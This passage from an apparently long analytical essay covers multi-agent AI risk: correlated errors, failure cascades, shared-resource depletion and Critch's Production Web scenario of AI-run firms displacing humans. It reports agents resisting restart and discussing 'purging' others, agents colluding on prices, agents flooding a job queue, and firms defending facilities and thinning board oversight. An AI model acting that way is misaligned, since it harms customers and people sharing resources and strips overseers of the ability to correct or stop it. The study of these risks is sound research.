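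We know less about the effect of different contexts. Kohli reworded his instructions and reversed the order of the possible answers, and the effective number hardly changed. When he asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 1.9. But all nine models received the same version each time, so these tests do not show what would happen if each had its own instructions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that differences between runs, which it attributes to different versions of the prompt, accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors in six models. These experiments did not test agents that have worked for one client for months, which differ from their copies by much more than the wording of a prompt.

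### Testing and repairing identical agents

Identical agents are easier to test. If all the assistants in Case A would misread the security notice, a developer can discover this by showing it to one of them. With a thousand different models, the developer would have to test each one.

But the developer has to think of the right test. In the earlier example, a trigger makes all 10,000 agents fail on one day in a thousand. If the developer tests one agent on 100 randomly chosen situations, there is about a 10% chance that the test includes the trigger. Testing all 10,000 agents on the same situations does not improve that chance. Likewise, CrowdStrike's repeated successes gave false reassurance because none of the earlier files used the faulty part.

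Developers can also release a change to a few agents first. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending files to small groups of machines and checking the results before sending them to more. This works well when the change itself causes an immediate failure. It would not help in Case A if the notice reached every office on the same morning, long after the developer had finished releasing the model.

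A model that checks another may miss errors that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Anderson recommends that the systems monitoring agents run on different models, ideally from different families. That seems sensible, but Kohli's results suggest that such monitors would still miss many of the same errors.

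The agents are easier to fix when one correction works for every copy. If they run on their developer's servers, the developer may be able to correct them all at once. However, this would not undo the harm they had already done. In Case A, correcting the assistants would stop them from shutting down more software, but a million offices would still have to get their systems running again, and many would need the same specialists on the same day.

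## Failures that spread from agent to agent

The assistants in Case A would all fail even if they never exchanged a message. In Case B, a fault at one cloud firm sets off a chain of reactions across several industries. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failing part makes others fail. A cascade can start with a single fault or with a shared error that disables many parts at once.

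### How far one failure spreads

In the simplest model, each failure directly causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A small increase in R therefore raises the total sharply when R is already close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each failure 10% more infectious and the expected damage ten times as large.

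An operator may not notice how close R is to 1. Suppose the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for many small, independent chances. At R = 0.99, 37% of first failures cause no others, and roughly one in sixty leads to more than a thousand. An operator who has seen twenty failures die out could easily conclude that every failure in the system will.

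If R is above 1, a cascade can still die out by chance while it is small. At R = 1.5, this happens 42% of the time. The other 58% of cascades grow until they start to run out of parts that can still fail.

For AI agents, R is the number of other agents that each one contacts, multiplied by the chance that a contact passes the failure on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) states the same rule for ideas, which tend to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a meeting passes the idea on. If each agent sends a mistaken report to 200 others, R is 2 even if 99% of them catch the mistake.

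The model assumes that R stays constant and that the supply of working parts never runs out. In a real system, R falls as people make repairs and as fewer parts remain to fail. R also depends on where the failure starts, since some parts have far more connections than others. And R can rise during a cascade, because the parts that still work have to carry more of the load.

### Shifting load and mutual dependence

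Suppose ten servers each carry 80 units of work and can carry 100. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89 units each and keep running. If two fail, the remaining eight carry exactly 100 each. If three fail, the remaining seven would have to carry about 114 each, so they all fail. No single R describes this system, since the first two failures cause no others and the third causes all the rest.

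Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002) modelled this process in networks such as power grids and the internet. The load on a point is the number of shortest routes between other points that pass through it, as *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) explains. Each point can carry its original load multiplied by 1 + α, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When one point fails, traffic takes new routes, some other points exceed their limits and fail, and the traffic moves again. Motter and Lai measured the damage by the share of the network that remained in one connected piece.

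Research has found that in a network where a few points carry most of the traffic, losing one key point can bring down a substantial part of the whole. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a random failure in such a network usually starts no cascade, because most points carry little. Surviving ordinary faults is therefore little evidence that the network would survive the loss of a key point. Watching a failed part's neighbours doesn't help much either. In *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), a simulation of the British high-voltage grid, the loss of one line overloaded others far away.

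Failures can also pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. If power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity, a failed station can shut down computers, which can shut down more stations. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which one failed station leads to a blackout across more than half of the system.

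An earlier paper by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues with the same title, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), found that when the number of connections varies widely from point to point, random failures do less damage in a single network but more damage in interdependent ones. An engineer who made each network robust separately could therefore make the pair more fragile.

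These models describe abstract networks, whereas a real grid has operators and protective equipment. But they fit Case B, where payments need cloud services, cloud services need electricity, and the agents that manage the electricity need the cloud.

### Perrow's two conditions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties of systems that produce such accidents. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. It has tight coupling if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and little chance to pause or substitute something else.

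Perrow thought that complex interactions and tight coupling together make serious accidents practically inevitable, even if they are rare. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so people have weeks to fix a problem. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough for operators to see what is going wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

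Todd La Porte and other researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents, by training constantly and paying attention to small errors. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it is less reassuring for agents whose thousands of owners do not train together and may not know that their agents interact.

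### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the main findings of the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). That report is by the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and of shares.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when volume rose, even if the extra volume was only other traders passing contracts among themselves.

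High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the futures contracts at first, as did other intermediaries and longer-term buyers. But intermediaries make money by reselling what they buy, and their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

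In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment a safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

Many individual shares went on falling. The drop triggered orders that investors had left to sell if a price fell too far, at a time when few people were buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

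The crash did not require any program to change its aims or even its habits. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash just as they had on the previous three days. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The sell program followed its owner's instructions exactly. The crash happened because the order was so large compared with what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

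### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other firms. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, an AWS database service in Virginia that many other services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began in the automation that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. One component writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of another component apply the plans independently, so that a fault in one would not stop the others.

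Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted that old plan, which removed all of the database's addresses. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

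They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after a little over two and a half hours. The wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours more, as these Pacific times show:

| Time | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Programs could not reach the database | Its address record was empty |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Customers could not start new virtual machines | The system that manages physical servers had lost touch with them while the database was down |
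| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | New machines started, but some had no working network connection | A backlog of network settings had built up |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some applications lost connections | Automatic health checks removed working equipment from service |

The recovery itself caused the delay after 2:25 a.m. The managing system had to renew a short lease with every physical server. It had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no recovery procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which emptied the queues.

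The health checks caused trouble because they tested new machines before the machines' network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed one test and left service, then passed the next and came back. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then started automatic transfers that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the transfers, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

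The outage met both of Perrow's conditions. Nobody had planned for the two copies to interact as they did, and the leases left little time to work out what was happening. The services depended on one another, so some of the tools engineers needed for the repair did not work until they found a temporary way to reach the database. The outage also stopped the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

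Neither event involved language-model agents. The trading programs of 2010 long predate them, and Amazon's account describes conventional automation. The two cases show that narrow programs that don't seek power can cause a large cascade, but not that language-model agents would behave the same way. Both events also fell far short of a catastrophe in Turner's sense, since the market recovered within an hour in 2010 and the last affected AWS customers recovered after about a day.

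### Errors in networks of language-model agents

Language-model agents might stop a cascade more easily than conventional software, because they can read a message and doubt it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent instead tends to accept another agent's flawed result where a person might question it. The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally, and later experiments have produced conflicting results.

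In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common frameworks for running teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many others came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the work. The error spread one step at a time when agents passed work along a chain, but when a manager directed the team, it reached nearly every agent as soon as the manager accepted it.

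Where an error started mattered as much as it does in Motter and Lai's model. In the two frameworks with a manager, an error that began with the manager infected the whole team. One that began with an ordinary worker had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also derive a version of R for such teams:

R ≈ β × ρ(A) / δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up an error from another agent's message, and δ is the chance in each round that it drops the error. ρ(A) measures how strongly the agents' connections feed back into one another, and equals 4 if every agent reads the messages of four others. In teams without a manager, the best fit to the data was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With four connections each, R is about 59, largely because an agent that has accepted an error keeps repeating it for about 40 rounds. In a strictly one-way chain,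 ρ(A) is 0 and the formula predicts no growth, even though an error at the start can still travel to the end.

The result is probably worse than what would happen in everyday use, because Xie and colleagues put the outdated notice into the first agent's own instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they instead inserted a bare false claim through an ordinary channel, it reached the team's final product in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting they report, though it did so in 47% of runs in one setting.

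In other experiments, agents reduced or resisted errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had agents on three different models answer factual questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. It scored each answer for unsupported claims, from 0 (none) to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true statements along with the unsupported ones. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that debated one another adopted misinformation at rates between 10% and 32%. In all nine main comparisons, they adopted it less often than they adopted what other peers said.

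The difference may come from what the agents do with a message. Jamshidi's agents all worked on the same answer, so each was in effect a reviewer. Xie's agents built further work on what they received, and an agent writing code has less reason to ask whether the data source is right. Most agents in Case B would be like Xie's, because a bank's agent has a payment to confirm and no reason to audit the cloud firm.

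*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find weak arrangements of agents in advance. It measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these measurements to predict how errors travel through the team. Across three models and six ways of organising the agents, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The study tested teams answering knowledge and reasoning questions. It did not test agents of rival firms whose connections nobody has mapped.

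### Can misaligned ideas spread?

Agents can also pass on goals. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that agents adopt and then try to spread to other agents. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them such an idea and the wish to spread it. In another, agents talked in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files.

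Some ideas spread, including an ideology of AI dominance over people, but harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding project, three of the six models resisted the dominance ideology completely. In the pairs, agents passed an idea on in 55% of meetings if they had copied it into the file that defines their role, and in 17% if they had stored it elsewhere. By the 1/p rule, the idea would need about two meetings per agent to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second.

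At present the spread is easy to prevent. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for versions of the ideas that would get past the warning. Some warned agents talked infected ones out of the idea. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass it on. On an imitation social network, the researchers' usual method produced no idea that kept spreading through posts alone, and they found no evidence of a very successful one on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They judge the risk real but currently limited, and warn that larger networks may give such ideas more chances to develop.

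Some of the agents infected with the ideology of AI dominance tried to make their new mission survive a restart and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined. These agents had begun to seek power, so a catastrophe that spread in this way would support Turner's conjecture. A counterexample would have to come from ordinary mistakes and reactions, and warning agents about suspicious ideas does little to prevent those.

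### Slowing a cascade down

Damping is anything that reduces how many further failures each failure causes, or how quickly it causes them. Suppose each agent contacts 15 others and passes on an error 10% of the time, so that R is 1.5. Limiting each agent to nine contacts, which can be done without knowing what the error is, lowers R to 0.9. The expected total is then ten failures, however many agents there are.

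A circuit breaker stops activity altogether when some measurement goes out of range. The exchange's safeguard in 2010 worked this way, pausing trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price of the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to return, and an auction then set a new starting price.

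Shutting some things down on purpose can also help. Motter showed in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* that removing lightly loaded points just after the first failure can make a cascade much smaller. These points send traffic into the network but carry little for others, so removing them relieves the rest. AWS similarly held back background tasks during the outage so that requests with somebody waiting for an answer could go through.

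Damping failed in the same outage when health checks, which exist to contain faults, removed working equipment, much as Perrow would have expected. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail, to limit incoming work according to queue length, and to test the recovery procedure that collapsed.

People are often too slow to damp a cascade. If every failure causes two others within two seconds, a cascade can reach a million agents in about 40 seconds. AWS's engineers were already working on the outage, but they needed 50 minutes to identify the source of the original fault. Their monitoring detected the health-check problem at 6:52 a.m., and they turned off the harmful transfers more than two and a half hours later. An automatic mechanism has to halt the cascade first, though a person can decide when to restart.

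The designers of an automatic stop have to choose in advance what triggers it and how long it lasts. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee that reviewed the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. Designers could instead make agents wait for a person's approval before any drastic step, which matters most when the step can't be undone, as in automated military retaliation. But waiting loses much of the speed people use agents for, and a firm whose rivals don't wait has a reason to stop requiring approval.

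A pause also protects only the part of the system it covers. The 2010 pause steadied the E-mini while hundreds of shares kept falling. In Case B, the cloud firms that lock out newcomers and the banks that freeze payments are each using their own circuit breaker, and these local stops carry the failure from one industry to the next. To limit that spread, somebody would have to decide which services must keep running when the others stop, and get agents with different owners to respect the decision.

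## Many agents using up a shared resource

In Case C, each purchasing agent buys the water its client wants, and together they run down the supply. Nothing breaks, whereas a cascade starts with a failure. Economists call this situation a commons problem. Many users share a limited resource, and each gains by using more of it, but all of them bear the cost.

Suppose that n agents share a resource and that agent i uses xᵢ units of it. A simple formula for what the agent gets is

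payoff of agent i = b × xᵢ − (c / n) × (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ)

where:

- b is what a unit is worth to the agent that uses it;
- c is the damage that using a unit does, which all n agents share equally.

Taking one more unit brings an agent a benefit of b and does damage of c, which all n agents share equally. The agent therefore gains by taking the unit whenever b is more than c/n, while the group loses whenever b is less than c. Suppose a unit is worth 1 and taking it does damage worth 10. A sole owner would leave it alone, and so would two users, since each would bear 5. But each of 1,000 users would take it, because its own share of the damage is only 0.01.

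### An aquifer with a thousand buyers

Suppose the aquifer in Case C holds 2,000 units of water and refills by 1,000 units a year. A thousand agents each draw 1.2 units a year. Together they take 200 units a year more than the rain replaces, so the aquifer is empty in ten years.

| Change | Total draw per year | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 10 years |
| One agent stops buying | 1,198.8 | 10 years and 22 days |
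| One agent cuts back to 1.0 | 1,199.8 | 10 years and 4 days |
| Half the agents cut back to 1.0 | 1,100 | 20 years |
| All agents cut back to 1.0 | 1,000 | Never |

Every agent here makes a tiny difference, whereas nearly every agent on the electricity grid made none. Removing one agent entirely makes the resource last about three weeks longer. An agent that cuts back alone gives up 2 units over ten years and makes the resource last four days longer for all 1,000 agents. If half the agents cut back, the other half go on drawing 1.2 units for twice as long, so the agents that don't cut back benefit most.

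If the agents emptied this aquifer, 1,000 units would still arrive each year, leaving them with 1.0 unit each, the same as if they had held back from the start. But they would have lost their reserve against drought, and perhaps the aquifer itself if seawater seeped in.

Overuse is more dangerous when the refill depends on how much is left, as it does with fish. A standard formula for this is

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S / K)

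where S is the present stock, K is the most the waters can support, and r sets the speed. Regrowth is fastest when the stock is half of K. Below that level, each fish caught also reduces the next year's growth, so a shortage this year makes a worse one likely next year.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized the term "tragedy of the commons" for such failures in 1968. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) cites the work of Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can avoid this outcome by monitoring use of the shared resource and punishing overuse with graduated penalties. The thousand water buyers have no such arrangement, and it is not known whether AI agents would create one.

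### Flooding a job queue

In the same August 2026 series as the fight over the server, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic gives figures only for that run, which may have been extreme.

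Anthropic expects sudden scarcity wherever many agents make similar decisions about resources, because copies of one model tend to react alike. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case outside the laboratory. Programs that collect training data for language models competed to download code from small hosting sites and accidentally sent so much traffic that some sites went down.

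The agents in the queue test sought no power by the working definition. Their task was to get their own jobs to run, and the flood of requests was a side effect. Blocking rivals' requests would have counted as seeking power. The damage is also easy to reverse, since bandwidth is available again as soon as the requests stop, whereas an overfished lake takes longer to recover.

### The fishing game

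Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the best-known test of how language models manage a shared resource that can collapse. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

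A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o did best, with survival in 53.3% of its 15 runs. The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. The other eight models in the main comparison never survived, and several of them emptied the lake in the first month. Agents in the groups that did so averaged 20 tons each, when they could have had 120 each over the year.

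Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. Most of the talk was negotiation, and the agents usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, which the researchers call universalization, lengthened survival by four months on average. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

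These models are now old, and later ones have done better at this kind of game. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version and found that large models could sustain the lake's fish stock with or without the reminder, while small ones failed without it. They also mixed models in one group and report that a strong model could lead weaker ones to behave more like it. They ran each repeated setting only three times.

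*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used a similar game with a pool of money that doubles each round. When all agents had equal power, only one tested model, o4-mini, let the pool collapse within twelve rounds. When one agent had more power than the rest, the result depended mainly on how much that agent took, and good reasoning by the others could not save the pool. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents sharing a network tended to cooperate when they had the chance, but that the results depended on the instructions and the model.

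### A reserve that cannot meet every demand

Agents in GovSim can talk and have no fixed needs to meet, which makes the game easier. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed both advantages. Four copies of one model each ran an electricity user with 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. Each had to cover its shortfall of 2.75 kWh, or 11 kWh in all, by drawing on a shared reserve, cutting demand or using the costly public grid. The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started half full and regrew according to the formula for fish.

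The researchers told each agent to keep its own service going. They mentioned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity for the whole group, but did not tell the agents to protect it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model in each setting. The settings differed only in how fast the reserve regrew.

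The table gives the average shortfall, or how far the reserve stood below the level where it regrows fastest. The last two columns show the values Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated for purely selfish users who plan ahead. The discount rate γ (gamma) sets how much weight these users give to later rounds.

| Fastest regrowth per round | Demand per round | Language models | Selfish planners, γ = 0.90 | Selfish planners, γ = 0.95 |
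|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 11 kWh | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 13–36% | 36% | 0% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39–58% | 58% | 0% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could meet their demand and ran it down when it could not. Even in the harshest setting, they could have avoided this if each agent had gone without about 0.46 kWh of its 10 kWh a night, by an estimate that ignores wear on the reserve. Instead, the reserve fell below its best level within five to seven rounds, and the agents then had less electricity for themselves.

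The last column shows, surprisingly, that users who cared only about themselves would have preserved the reserve if they had been patient enough to value service ten rounds ahead at 60% of its present value. If they had valued it at only 35% (γ = 0.90), they would have run the reserve down about as far as the worst of the language models did. So the models failed partly because they lacked foresight. Foresight can be enough to preserve the reserve in a group of four, because each user bears a quarter of the damage they cause.

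### Do larger groups or better models do worse?

Foresight helps a large group less, as the formula for the commons suggests. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 agents by having each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They asked for half of the strategies to be selfish and half to serve the group. In their resource game, each agent takes either an equal share of the stock or half that share. The stock recovers completely if every agent takes the half share, but nothing is left to regrow if they all take the full one.

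Under these rules, one agent that takes its full share in a group of 4 leaves the next round's stock 16% lower. In a group of 64, it leaves the stock only 0.8% lower but still doubles its own catch for that round. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others who were earning more. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of 4 ended at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%. The researchers think small groups fared better because some consisted entirely of cooperative agents, and other users then copied these successful agents.

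When every strategy was meant to serve the group, those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size, while those by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only 50% in groups of 64. The collapse came from letting users switch to whichever strategy scored higher. The game is also very simple, with two choices, no communication and strategies that nobody can revise during play.

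Whether more capable agents do better depends on what goes wrong. In GovSim, the models that could work out the sustainable catch survived, and most newer models can work it out. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, which fits Anthropic's conclusion from the fight over the server. A highly capable agent among the thousand water buyers would correctly calculate that its own restraint would make the water last only four days longer.

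More capable agents could instead agree to limit their use. Anthropic put three to eight profit-seeking sellers in a pricing game, where each would gain by undercutting the others but all would lose from a price war. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Even without communicating directly, sellers used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. This harms customers, but a commons requires the same kind of mutual restraint. These groups were small, and everyone could see at once if a member stopped cooperating, whereas a thousand buyers pumping from separate wells cannot see this unless someone meters the wells.

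The evidence on large groups is also limited because Willis and colleagues used the developers' smaller models, and their results may not apply to the strongest ones.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch describes the largest version of the commons story, which covers the whole planet, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells it in several variants, which he calls the Production Web. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems or organisations and none dominates.

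In the first variant, software companies sell assistants that help managers run their firms. It turns out that the assistants can do most of the managers' work. Firms that do not automate fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The most automated firms make deals faster and begin to trade materials, property, construction and electricity mainly with one another. Together with robot factories, they form a self-sufficient network. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

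People lose control in small steps. Human banks are too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to track the firms' activity. Goods become plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the firms are harming anyone. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

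This is a commons problem, but the firms in Critch's story hardly suffer when the water is gone, whereas the agents sharing the energy reserve harmed themselves. Foreseeing the loss would therefore not give the firms a selfish reason to hold back.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch changes the details from one variant to the next, but the ending stays the same. In the second variant, firms automate engineers before managers. In the third, banks and regulators adapt, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and relax their rules in turn. Critch calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps.

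His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may lead at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one walker from the restaurant than diverting that walker alone.

Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, the loop is competition, which rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including human workers. The aquifer could have a similar loop. If one agent stops buying and another farm takes up the water, removing the first agent does not delay depletion by even three weeks. Critch stresses that such processes can also be good, and he does not regard them as agents.

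Critch then gives two accounts of what destroyed humanity in his story. On the agent-focused account, many agents each played a significant part, but none was the main cause. On the agent-agnostic account, the cause was competitive pressure to produce, which created processes that excluded people first from control and then from existence. Critch compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. They suggest different remedies, however. One is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

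One reader who admired Critch's post doubted the strength of the loop. The stories depend on a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change available, but big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a change they dislike. This weakens the prediction that automation must prevail everywhere, though a much weaker loop would still be enough to drain an aquifer.

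### The story without defended factories

The automated organisations in the fast variant of the Production Web seek power, so it is not an example of a catastrophe without power-seeking. They place news stories to strengthen their bargaining position and give homeowners cars and yachts so that the owners will not support regulation. One organisation buys controlling shares in major property companies. Armed drones visit national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons, and three of the organisations divide the Earth among themselves and fortify their shares.

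The slower variants contain much less of this, but in them people cannot stop the firms partly because the facilities are "well-defended". Defending a factory against the people entitled to close it is power-seeking under the working definition, whether a single program or a whole firm decides to do it.

Suppose instead that the firms buy only the land and water their current orders require, build no defences, and obey every lawful instruction to stop. Three obstacles to shutting them down would remain, none of which requires an AI system to seek power. First, people depend on the firms for food, and in Critch's third variant a shutdown would mean fighting those people as well as the companies. Second, each country fears falling behind if it acts first. Third, regulators may not understand which firm is causing which shortage.

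They are enough to explain a long delay and a great deal of harm, but it is harder to see how they lead to extinction. If the firms were obedient, a government could order them to keep growing food and leave the drinking water alone, so it would not have to choose between closing them and letting its people die of thirst. Extinction would then require governments to fail, year after year, to give an order that they are still able to give. That is believable when quarrelling neighbours share one aquifer, but much less believable when the shared resource is the air.

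Competition could also select for power-seeking. In the comments on the post, Critch argued that organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to beat those with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. If so, the surviving firms will be those that accumulate resources, even if nobody designed them to. Case C is a clearer example of catastrophe without power-seeking than the Production Web, because its agents have a fixed job and nothing in the example selects for buyers that seek more than their clients need.

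### A failure of alignment or of agreement?

In the same comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Critch had described ordinary misalignment. He argued that an automated firm aligned with its shareholders would also trade, invest and produce as efficiently as it could, but he saw no reason for it to spend the proceeds against their interests, since shareholders need to drink and breathe. If water ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure it as other firms worked to secure electricity, and its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and help it look for a solution.

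Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition gradually reduces it. In his scenario, the automated executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop. Each executive has followed its instructions, and the firms as a group have drifted away from what people value.

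Christiano did not accept that such an executive was aligned. His central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent included a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really want, and a system that takes people's property and does not return it when they ask.

They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by caring for people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He considered an investor who saves 95% of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while investors on average save 99%. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%. Critch agreed that firms would lose little in the long run by supporting people, but he worried that in the early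 years, firms that ignored human values might pull ahead before anyone had negotiated a limit.

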